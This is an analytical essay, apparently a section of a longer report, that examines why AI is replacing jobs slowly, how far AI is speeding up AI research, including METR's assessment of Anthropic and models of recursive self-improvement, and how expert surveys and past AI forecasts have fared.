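This pattern fits the view of jobs as bundles of tasks, if junior jobs contain more routine work and less of the judgement and client contact that AI leaves to people. Employers also seem to be cutting back by not hiring. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that found 1.5 million fewer US white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend implied. The researchers wrote that the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place."

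Higher interest rates and over-hiring during the pandemic could also explain some of this decline. But Brynjolfsson's team argued in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) that interest rates are a poor explanation for a decline concentrated among the youngest workers. An October analysis by the Yale Budget Lab found no clear sign that AI had affected employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear*. The payroll data stop before the release of GPT-6, so they can't show how the newest models affect hiring.

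### Three reasons for slow replacement

AI may be replacing workers slowly because it can't do the whole job, because firms take time to reorganise, or because the law or customers require a person. Each explanation leads to different predictions.

| Explanation | What we should see | Would a breakthrough help? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing ability | Firms that remove people have to bring them back, and new firms need people for the same tasks as old ones | Perhaps |
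| Slow reorganisation | Gains grow with practice even when the model stays the same, and new firms pull ahead of old ones | Not much |
| Legal or social demand for people | People keep jobs that AI does equally well, and the pattern differs between countries with different rules | No |

There is some evidence for each. The forum post on call centres blames AI's lack of ability, saying "the tech isn't there yet", and mentions firms that let their call-centre staff go and rehired them shortly afterwards.

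Much of what He and colleagues found is consistent with slow reorganisation. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, and by more as they used it more. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in newer code and by about 12% in older code, though the estimate for older code was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. AI users' lead over other developers didn't clearly grow after any new model came out, but few non-users were left to compare them with.

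Electricity is the usual precedent for how AI might spread. Tawil notes that factories needed more than forty years to redesign their floors around electricity. AI could spread faster if new firms use it to take business from old ones that have not yet changed. In one experiment that Tawil cites, start-ups randomly chosen for training in using AI earned 1.9 times as much revenue as the others.

Law and custom matter most in medicine, legal work and finance, where licensing rules restrict which tasks AI may do. According to MarketBeat's *AI shakes up the call center industry*, the proposed Keep Call Centers in America Act would give callers a clear way to reach a person. Some customers will also pay for a human therapist or waiter however good the machine is. A breakthrough in learning methods would not let a machine provide a service if being human is part of it.

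Real cases often fit more than one explanation. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, replaced its 700-person customer service department with AI in 2023. It saved money, but customer satisfaction fell, and it later hired a handful of people back, according to Inquirer. Satisfaction may have fallen because the AI gave worse answers, which would be a lack of ability, or because customers disliked getting even good answers from a machine, which would be a social obstacle. Klarna could test this by having customers rate written answers without knowing who wrote them.

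When AI fails to replace a job, that suggests a need for a breakthrough only if AI lacks an ability the job requires, and even then more training with current methods may supply it. Low job losses are therefore weak evidence that AI needs new ideas. Heavy losses among young workers are also weak evidence that current methods are enough, since a firm can stop hiring juniors without automating a whole job. If slow reorganisation is the main obstacle, firms could keep replacing workers for years after AI stops improving.

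## Whether AI systems could supply the missing ideas

If AI lacks an ability that jobs require, systems built with current methods might discover how to add it, since AI now does much of the work of developing its successors. This is one form of recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI helps to build better AI. The idea dates back to at least 1965, when the mathematician Irving John Good wrote that a machine able to outdo people at every intellectual activity could also design better machines (quoted in Salvaggio 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*). In 2026, the leading companies began to publish figures on how much AI contributes to their own research.

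### Patel's argument

Patel (2026) gives the best-known recent version of the argument in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Earlier in the year, he would have said that superintelligence, meaning AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field, was at least most of a decade away. By November he expected it by 2030 and thought it could plausibly arrive in 2027.

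He has not withdrawn his complaint that models can't learn on the job. Replying to critics later that month, Patel said that AI systems are still worse than people at almost everything. But he now thinks that being very good at AI research would be enough to fix the rest:

1. AI is extremely good at well-scoped problems whose answers are easy to check, as its progress in mathematics shows.
2. Much AI research consists of such problems. A researcher changes the training recipe, trains a model and measures whether it got better.
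3. Automating that research would compress as much progress as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6, about six years' worth, into a single year.
4. The resulting systems would be more capable in general, so they could do the work that today's models can't.

The second step is the most controversial. Toby Ord objected that AI can prove theorems but shows little sign of asking important questions or opening new fields. Patel replies that AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem without that ability. He also thinks the ability matters less in AI research, because AI companies mainly want a recipe that trains better models, even if no one can explain why it works, while mathematicians want to understand their subject as well as settle conjectures.

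Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, believes that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier. Many researchers had already noticed that attention could carry information across long sequences and make training easier to run in parallel. Translation programs of the time mostly read a sentence one word at a time and used attention as an aid. The transformer kept the attention and dropped the word-by-word reading. On this account, the most important new algorithm of the past decade was a combination of known parts that somebody had to try. AI systems did something similar in mathematics when they applied known techniques to new problems.

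The example benefits from hindsight. In 2015, researchers could have combined the known parts in many ways, and nothing indicated which combination was right. A fairer test would be to train a model only on text written before 2015, give it a fixed budget for experiments, and see whether it found anything as good. Patel suggests a harder version of this test, in which a model that has read nothing written after 1700 has to work out general relativity.

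### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. These staff held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

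METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared the index's growth since October 2025 with its growth from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Analysis | Growth compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9× (95% confidence interval 1.5× to 2.8×) |
| Range across other reasonable analyses | 1.1× to 2.9× |
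| With models from all developers included | 1.4× |

METR judged overall that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. It offered two explanations for why the estimate was lower when all developers were included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

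Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Claude Mythos and no lasting change in pace. Including recent unreleased internal models makes that explanation hard to defend.

METR guessed that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration, but called this very uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, but thought other factors had helped start the acceleration in late 2025. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR found no bottleneck holding progress back. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself, but Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

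Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing between capabilities and safety.

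The assessment appeared two weeks before Anthropic sold shares to the public, when news of rapid progress could only help the share price. But the company had not been exaggerating in public, since its August risk report put the acceleration below a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, says that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of that version's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

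The doubling is therefore fairly good evidence about benchmark scores, many of which are close to their maximum. The 80% is a judgement that readers have to take on trust, and neither number measures how fast AI is improving at messy work.

### How much faster are the researchers?

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that researchers must have sped up far more than twofold. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the withheld evidence.) She reasons as follows:

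1. Progress comes from more training computation and from better software. AI mostly speeds up the software. If software normally supplies half the growth, it has to improve three times as fast to double the total. If it supplies two-thirds, 2.5 times is enough. To allow for uncertainty about AI's share, Cotra uses a range of two to three.
2. Better software requires both researchers' labour and computation for experiments. If the two matter equally, software progress rises with the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold gain needs four to nine times the labour.
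3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Keeping up the new pace takes a growing amount of labour, which brings the estimate for today to perhaps ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelvefold. Cotra uses a tenfold speed-up to mean that each researcher works as if ten days passed for every day outside. That is more than giving each researcher the output of a ten-person team, because ten people rarely get ten times as much done. She finds that if better AI then speeds up research further, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

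Outside experts had expected much less. *Where I stand on RSI* (Lambert, 2026) includes a summary of predictions that three researchers gave Patel in September. Charlie O'Neill of Baseten thought it would take five to ten years for AI to make AI researchers ten times as productive, and John Schulman thought it would take about two. Either Anthropic's staff have seen something that outsiders haven't, or they are counting a narrower kind of speed-up, such as how quickly they can set up an experiment.

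The companies' own figures show heavy use of AI:

| Company | Measure | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | merged code that Claude wrote, May 2026 | 80% |
| Anthropic | merged code per contributor per day, compared with before AI | 8× |
| Anthropic | AI research and development that Claude "leads" | under 1% in February, over 26% in August |
| OpenAI | agent workdays per human workday, mid-August | 3.1 |
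| OpenAI | daily agent use by the heaviest-using tenth of researchers | about $1,000 in early summer, over $7,000 by the end of August |

Salvaggio reports the first of these figures, METR the second, Patel the third and fifth, and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* the fourth.

These numbers measure activity more than results. If a researcher used to spend half her time coding, and each piece of code still needed as much other work as before, instant coding could only double her output. So the eightfold rise in code means either that she now uses code in place of other work, such as by testing five designs instead of reasoning about which is best, or that much of the extra code is worth little. Thomas Kwa of METR concluded that the average researcher had plausibly sped up more than twofold, though some of his colleagues disagreed.

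OpenAI warned in September that overall progress would probably lag behind its activity measures. It said it had built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. People still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue.

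### Choosing what to measure

Cindy Wu, a critic whose comment Patel answered, thinks he skipped the hard part, which is defining a score that captures the desired ability and that a model can't satisfy by cheating. Somebody has to do this before AI can improve the score. She thinks turning vague goals into such scores is most of the work of making AGI.

Patel answers that good measures already exist. In pretraining, developers can use the loss on text the model hasn't seen. They can also measure how quickly a system masters a new video game or how many open mathematical problems it solves. He adds that better learning algorithms tend to help far beyond the tasks they were invented for. Researchers designed the transformer for translation, and it turned out to be good at generating text and images. They first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming.

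This is a good answer for the most general abilities, but several of Patel's measures have already risen without AI becoming a competent office worker. GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than people, and AI systems have solved hundreds of open problems, yet the best models still fall short of Epoch AI's standard for staff work. An automated researcher that improved those scores further might not supply what is missing. It would need a measure such as how well an agent understands a client after six months, and each measurement would take six months.

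In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) makes a related point about Patel's fourth step. METR's evidence concerns the automation of AI research and does not show that an automated AI researcher would soon produce systems that match experts in every other field. People who expect a long wait usually doubt that it would, because the necessary data may be slow to collect outside AI research. An agent in a data centre can run a thousand training experiments overnight, but learning whether a rejected supplier accepted the explanation in a letter takes longer.

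Patel's argument is therefore strongest if the missing idea is a general way to learn from less data, because that would reduce the need for records of every job. It is weaker if AI lacks the data itself.

### Experiments cost computation

A new training method is only a proposal until someone tests it, and tests use chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model by Ryan Greenblatt:

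software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment computation^0.45

With computation fixed, ten times the labour speeds up software progress about 3.5-fold, and a hundred times the labour only 12.6-fold.

The same formula offers another explanation of METR's result. METR ruled out faster growth in the computation used for *training*, but a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computation for experiments. If Anthropic increased computation for experiments in proportion to its researchers' productivity, labour would account for only 55% of the combined effect. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the acceleration would then fall from 80% to below half. Anthropic's spending on experiments isn't public, so this explanation relies on what the company had an incentive to do.

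The main reply is that METR looked for bottlenecks inside the company and found none. Better AI might also choose experiments more carefully or learn more from small ones. But METR could not publish its details about bottlenecks, and a company that hasn't reached a limit at twice the old speed may still reach one at ten times the old speed.

Nathan Lambert expects several limits to combine to produce what he calls "lossy self-improvement". He thinks the research that AI can automate is too narrow to outweigh the exponential costs that scaling laws imply. Each additional agent working in parallel contributes less, and building a strong model also depends on money, chips and company politics, which AI can do little to speed up. He accepts that designing and running experiments may soon go ten times faster, but not that people will form hypotheses or develop intuition ten times faster. He therefore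 sees AI research agents mainly as a way to keep progress going as it gets more expensive.

### When acceleration sustains itself

Whether faster research leads to ever faster research depends on two things. Each improvement gives the next round of research more capable AI labour, but it also uses up one of the easier ideas. Suppose AI does all the research labour and the supply of computation for experiments stays fixed. Using Greenblatt's exponent, the time it takes to double the efficiency of the software changes like this:

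next doubling time = last doubling time × d / m^0.55

- d is how many times more research the next doubling requires than the last one did.
- m is how many times more effective AI labour becomes after each doubling.

If m^0.55 is greater than d, each doubling takes less time than the one before, so progress keeps accelerating. If it is smaller, progress slows down. The table assumes, for illustration, that each doubling takes 1.5 times as much research as the last and that the first takes 12 months.

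| AI labour after each doubling (m) | Second doubling | Third | Fourth | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 14.4 months | 17.3 months | 20.7 months | fades |
| 2.1× | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | steady |
| 4× | 8.4 months | 5.9 months | 4.1 months | accelerates |

In the last row, the formula gives an unlimited number of doublings within 40 months. In practice, a constraint it omits, such as the time a training run takes, would limit the number. More chips for experiments would speed up the doublings in every row, but progress would then depend partly on how fast factories can make chips.

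In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Ramez Naam (2026) estimates that the feedback loop of AI improving AI would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, even if AI automated research completely. He argues that maintaining the present pace already takes exponentially growing resources, so better AI may be needed just to avoid slowing down. He still expects very rapid progress by the standards of other technologies.

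One of Naam's arguments, published in September, was that nobody was seeing runaway acceleration. METR's report six weeks later weakens that argument somewhat, but a year at twice the old speed can't show whether the speed will keep rising. AI could have given research a single large boost that will fade as ideas get harder to find. A further rise over the next year would be much better evidence for Cotra's extrapolation, especially if Anthropic published how much computation its experiments used, so that outsiders could separate the effect of AI from that of more chips.

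Finding one or two missing algorithms doesn't require a self-sustaining loop. If people would have needed six years without AI, doubling the pace throughout would cut that to three. This assumes that AI speeds up the search for new algorithms as much as it speeds up benchmark progress, but METR didn't measure whether it does.

### Could today's AI invent its replacement?

In Patel's September discussion, O'Neill gave a different kind of answer when Patel asked why the world might not have changed radically by 2036. O'Neill wondered how far the current recipe, a transformer trained with reinforcement learning, is from the best learner that could run on a chip. If it is far away, a huge population of AI agents might refine the recipe until little improvement was left, without finding the better one. This could happen even if a company ran hundreds of thousands of copies of an agent 0.1% better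 than every human at AI research, which people imagine would be enough to overwhelm any bottleneck.

Schulman gave a more familiar reason. Each new model catches up with people in some areas, but its remaining weaknesses, such as poor judgement and difficulty checking its own work, then limit overall progress. So a model that writes vastly more code than a person doesn't make a researcher a hundred times more productive.

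There is little evidence yet that AI can produce important new ideas about learning. The agents METR tested on the NanoGPT speedrun found only small improvements, and the latest models mostly reused existing ideas on Epoch AI's research tasks. The strongest counterevidence comes from mathematics, where combining known techniques has been enough for AI to solve problems that people had failed to solve for decades.

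How much originality AI needs depends on how big the missing idea is. Researchers have already proposed several candidates, including networks whose parts learn at different speeds, Sutton's separate learning speed for every weight, and LeCun's method of predicting abstract summaries. Nobody has shown that any of them works well enough at the scale of a leading language model. Current agents are suited to trying hundreds of variations and combinations because the work is well defined and can produce a measurable result, although it would use a lot of computation.

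A replacement for backpropagation would be much harder to find this way. Developers have spent many years tuning the existing recipe, so a completely different one would probably score worse at first, and an agent that keeps whatever improves the score would discard it. A person might persist with an unpromising method for years because of a theory about why it should work, as some researchers did with neural networks. An AI system could in principle do the same, but training it to choose such methods well would be difficult, because each choice takes years to succeed or fail. Lambert says he would change his mind about how fast progress will be if AI made imaginative breakthroughs of this kind.

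### If AI finds the idea, did current methods suffice?

Suppose that in 2029 a system built with today's methods invents an algorithm that lets agents learn on the job, and that agents trained with it can do most human work. Suppose also that no system could do that work without the new algorithm. An optimist and a sceptic could both claim to have been right, the optimist because today's methods led to this result and the sceptic because it required a new idea.

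| Claim | In this case |
|---|---|
| Systems built with today's methods can do most human work | false |
| Machines can do most human work without any new idea about how they learn | false |
| People don't have to find the new idea | true |
| Continuing with today's methods leads to machines that can do most human work | true |

The first two claims are about the systems that end up doing the work, and the other two are about how those systems get developed. Patel's argument supports only the last two. It even assumes that today's models lack something for the automated researchers to fix.

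Other cases are less clear. If the AI system found a thousand small improvements but no new principle, all four claims would be true. If it found a new algorithm that only made the work cheaper, the claims about ability could still be true, but today's methods might have cost too much to compete with wages. If a person suggested the general direction, agents ran 10,000 experiments and another person noticed the important result, it would be hard to say who had found the idea.

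How to word the question depends on why someone is asking it. An investor deciding whether to pay for another data centre can concentrate on the route, because the chips may pay for themselves whether people or AI systems supply the missing ideas. A safety researcher also needs to know what the final system will be like. Paul Christiano's practical reason for studying prosaic AGI was that researchers could already write down roughly what its code would look like. If AI invents a different kind of learner, the systems that do most human work may behave in ways that research on today's models didn't cover, and people may have little time to study them before companies deploy them.

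## Forecasts, expert surveys and how earlier predictions fared

Both sides of the argument cite expert opinion, but the dates experts give depend heavily on how a survey words its questions, and many have already proved wrong. Some of the people who expect AGI soonest also think it may need new ideas, so predicting AGI soon doesn't always mean believing that current methods are enough.

### What the surveys asked

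Sceptics often quote a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), part of a study that ran from summer 2024 to spring 2025. The AAAI asked its community whether "scaling up current AI approaches" was likely to produce AGI. Of the 475 respondents, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely. About two-thirds of respondents gave academia as their main affiliation, 19% worked in corporate research and about a fifth were students (AAAI, 2025).

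Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* presented the result as a verdict on scaling up large language models, but the AAAI had asked a broader question. Neither the question nor the article separates people who think AGI needs one more algorithm from people who would replace deep learning altogether. The AAAI also didn't ask about jobs or costs.

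Some of the reasons people gave at the time now look weaker. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who helped organise the study, told Live Science that the gains from scaling since GPT-4 had been "incremental and expensive". Some respondents said that benchmark scores had levelled off and that GPT-5 had never appeared, but OpenAI released GPT-5 later that year, and scores have risen steeply since. The 76% could still be right, because the later gains owed a lot to trained reasoning, which was a new algorithm and not just more scale.

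The largest survey is older. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, collected answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. They asked about complete automation in two ways:

- When will "unaided machines" be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers? The 1,714 people who answered gave an even chance by 2047.
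- When will machines be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply? The 774 people who answered gave an even chance by 2116.

Both questions told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption", so the gap can't be due to a requirement for economic deployment, although Sarma and colleagues describe the second target as including one. But the questions differed in other ways. Before giving a date for all occupations, people considered a truck driver, a surgeon, a shop assistant and an AI researcher, then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated, which may have made them think of hard cases. Only the question about tasks told them to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap, but it exceeded sixty years in all three of their surveys, from 2016, 2022 and 2023.

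Small changes of format matter too. Some respondents estimated the chance that machines would do every task by certain years, while others estimated the year in which that chance would reach certain levels. The first group put an even chance 34 years away and the second group 17, which means 2057 or 2040 for the same event. The published date of 2047 combines them. Turning each person's three answers into a curve, and then merging the curves, takes further judgement calls, as Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*

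A newer survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), included a cost limit in its definition of AGI. Experts answered in April and May 2026. The definition required a commercial system that could outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and that cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour.

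The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed and, if that happened, a median date of 2050. Together these imply about a 40% chance by 2050, half of 80%. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, gave a median date of 2047. The standard of ability is stricter than most human work requires, since an average accountant falls well short of the 90th percentile. The price limit is looser than a competitive wage, but if prices kept falling at least fivefold a year, a system at the limit would match human cost within about a year.

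Answers also depend on who is asked. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a survey published by Anthropic, found that more than half of the company's staff thought AI could handle at least four-fifths of their current work by 2030. Only 5% of US workers expected this for their own jobs. Anthropic's staff know the newest models better, but they also do an unusual amount of work that AI is good at, so both groups could be right about their own jobs.

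### Current forecasts by individuals

The forecasts in the table date from September to November 2026, and each has a different target.

| Forecaster | Target | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo and his team | AI researchers so good that a company would rather fire all its human ones than give up the AI | likely in 2027 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo and his team | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
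| Shane Legg, co-founder of DeepMind | "Minimal AGI" | 65% before 2028 |
| Demis Hassabis | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | within two to three years |
| John Schulman | AI that makes AI researchers ten times as productive | about two years |
| Ege Erdil | full automation | even chance by 2040 |

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the team's forecasts, which assume that nobody deliberately slows development. Digg reported Legg's estimate, and the Free Press Journal reported Hassabis's. None of the targets sets a maximum price, and only Erdil's and the one for white-collar work are about most jobs.

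Since Hassabis thinks one or two big ideas may still be missing, he presumably expects researchers to find them quickly. Schulman's forecast is about research productivity, and he is more cautious about what follows. He told Patel that people at first treat each new model as AGI, but after a month or so it starts to feel dumb. He thought it was hard to predict how many more times this would happen.

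Definitions matter most when the expected date is close. In *Six milestones for AI automation*, Cotra (2026) says that changing the definition of powerful AI can easily double or triple a median forecast of a few years. For example, AI might be able to do AI research without people, a point Cotra calls "adequacy", long before it can do so nearly as fast as with them. She counts AI research as fully automated only if firing all of the leading company's technical staff would slow its progress by less than 25%.

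Kokotajlo has moved his forecasts both later and earlier. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described superhuman AI arriving in 2027, which they considered the most likely year, although their median dates were later. By early 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" was late 2029. An automated coder is AI so useful that a company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. He moved this median to mid-2028 in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and it hardly changed in August, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026).

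Then METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The forecasting team now expects AI to replace human *researchers* in 2027, earlier than Kokotajlo had expected it to replace programmers. In August, the chance that AI would speed up progress this much by November was less than 4% under even the most aggressive version of the team's forecasting model. The team calls its analysis of what went wrong "highly preliminary", so the new dates don't yet rest on a proven model.

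Others changed their forecasts at the same time. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports experts saying that superintelligence may arrive as soon as 2027. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agrees that this is possible but worries that some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 not far below 50%, and says that much of the evidence was available months earlier.

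### Where Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil of Google DeepMind gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gave it more than 50%.

Their main disagreement is about a "software-only singularity", in which AI keeps improving AI without more chips or much new data from the real world. The improvement would have to continue for many orders of magnitude before fading. Erdil said the result might be something like ten years of progress in six months, but thought there was too little evidence to expect it.

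Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated in 2027. After that, he expects weaknesses such as the need for too much data to "melt away relatively quickly", so his forecast doesn't require today's models to learn a job as efficiently as a person. Erdil could agree with him about everything today's models can do and still expect a much longer wait, because he doubts that faster research will keep leading to still faster research.

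Erdil expects progress to continue. He predicts that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop, and that robots will be able to do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. Kokotajlo predicts superintelligence for the same year.

Erdil has already changed his mind a good deal. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2025, he thought AI was about 30 years from doing "literally everything" a remote worker does. That year he also told Epoch AI that some of his November 2023 forecasts had been too conservative, especially about mathematics. He recalled that he and Kokotajlo had differed by a factor of about ten in 2023. They still differ by about that much in years from now, since 2040 is more than 13 years away and Kokotajlo's date for white-collar work is one or two years away.

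### Eight predictions and what happened

Nobody can check a forecast of AGI until AGI arrives or the date passes, but some narrower predictions have come due. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists the predictions below by Hinton and Altman, and the first by Amodei, as missed. The survey estimate comes from VentureBeat, and the comparison for *AI 2027* comes from *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026).

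| Date | Prediction | Outcome by December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2016 | Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks: people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning will do better within five years, or perhaps ten | hospitals still train and employ radiologists | too fast |
| March 2022 | Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist: deep learning "is hitting a wall" | AI reached gold-medal standard at the mathematical olympiad in 2025 and proved the Riemann hypothesis in 2026 | wrong |
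| October 2023 | AI researchers: an even chance of solving something like a Millennium Prize problem in 27 years | AI solved two of the prize problems within about three years | much too slow |
| January 2025 | Sam Altman: the first AI agents may "join the workforce" in 2025 and change what companies produce | the best agent completed 2.5% of Remote Labor Index projects that October | too fast |
| March 2025 | Dario Amodei: AI will write 90% of code in three to six months | Claude wrote 80% of Anthropic's merged code in May 2026 | too fast |
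| April 2025 | *AI 2027*: dated milestones for AI abilities, computing and revenue | progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, later revised to 75% | somewhat too fast |
| May 2025 | Amodei: AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs in one to five years | no widespread job losses, but fewer young workers in exposed occupations | open until 2030 |
| July 2025 | Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, forecasts AI's advance in mathematics, and Marcus calls it "pure fantasy" | AI solved hundreds of open problems in 2026 | Schmidt right, Marcus wrong |

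The original wording of several of these predictions matters. The ten years Hinton allowed as a hedge ended last month. His prediction was about how well software would read scans, but he treated that task as a radiologist's whole job. Altman said "may" and Amodei said "could", so their predictions are harder to refute than the headlines suggested.

Marcus's essay argued for combining neural networks with symbolic methods, which are programs that manipulate explicit rules. Today's agents do write and run programs, and their progress came from more than ordinary scaling. So the milder claim that scaling alone wouldn't be enough has held up better than his title. But the title was a very poor guide to what AI would be able to do by 2026.

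Researchers as a group did little better on mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 of them was that AI would solve an unsolved problem of this kind in about 2054, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). That was four years later than the 2023 survey implied, although models had improved in between.

Todd, who had argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, also checked his own forecasts. He had expected AI to reach 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. He finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated the pace of progress the most, AI experts also underestimated it, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. When a leader said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18 months.

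Forecasts for software in 2025, by contrast, were too high. *AI 2027* predicted that the best system would score 85% by the middle of the year on a test of repairing real programs, but the best score was 74.5%. The 421 participants in a separate survey, whom Epoch AI describes as fairly junior and expecting AGI relatively soon, predicted 88% by the end of the year, and the result was 81%. They underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half.

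Sceptics have mostly underestimated what AI would be able to do, especially on tasks where a computer can check the answer, while optimists have mostly expected those abilities to change companies and jobs sooner than they have. Todd notes that forecasters who expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now were right, though many of them underestimated the technology.

Eight predictions are a small and biased sample. The AI Forecast Ledger collects the most prominent claims, which tend to be extreme. Of its five settled predictions, only one came true, that AI would win a gold medal at the mathematical olympiad by 2025. The record also leaves out predictions without dates. LeCun and Sutskever argue that current training misses something basic, but unlike Hinton's prediction, their arguments have no deadline, so their absence from the list of failures isn't evidence that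 they are right.

### How much weight the older surveys deserve

The dates from the 2023 survey deserve little weight as predictions of when AI will be able to do desk work. Its respondents were off by more than twenty years on the most famous question that has since been resolved, and they answered before trained reasoning existed. But experts have also been too hopeful about some tasks, so not every date should move two decades earlier. Of the 18 milestones that Grace and colleagues asked about in both 2016 and later surveys, researchers had pushed 15 further into the future.

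Later results bear differently on the AAAI's 76%, because it concerns whether something is missing from current methods rather than when AI will reach a milestone. AI's results in mathematics don't refute the view that something is missing, but most respondents answered before seeing what reinforcement learning would do with existing models. It would be worth asking them again, with separate answers for "more of the same training", "a new algorithm" and "a different paradigm".

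Even the 2026 panel's forecasts are partly out of date. The median expert expected the longest 80% time horizon at the end of the year to be 3.4 hours, but METR published an estimate of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos three days before the survey closed. The experts gave a 50% chance of reaching eight hours by 2030. At the recent doubling time of 3.6 months, that would take about five months from Mythos. The experts also answered before GPT-6 Astra's success at the ARC games, METR's report on Anthropic and most of the year's mathematical results.

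Older forecasts deserve more weight for physical work and for jobs that depend on judgement or long experience with a client, because the advances of 2026 are weaker evidence about such work. Many of the researchers surveyed in 2023 may have been thinking of these jobs when they gave a date by which the last occupation could be automated.
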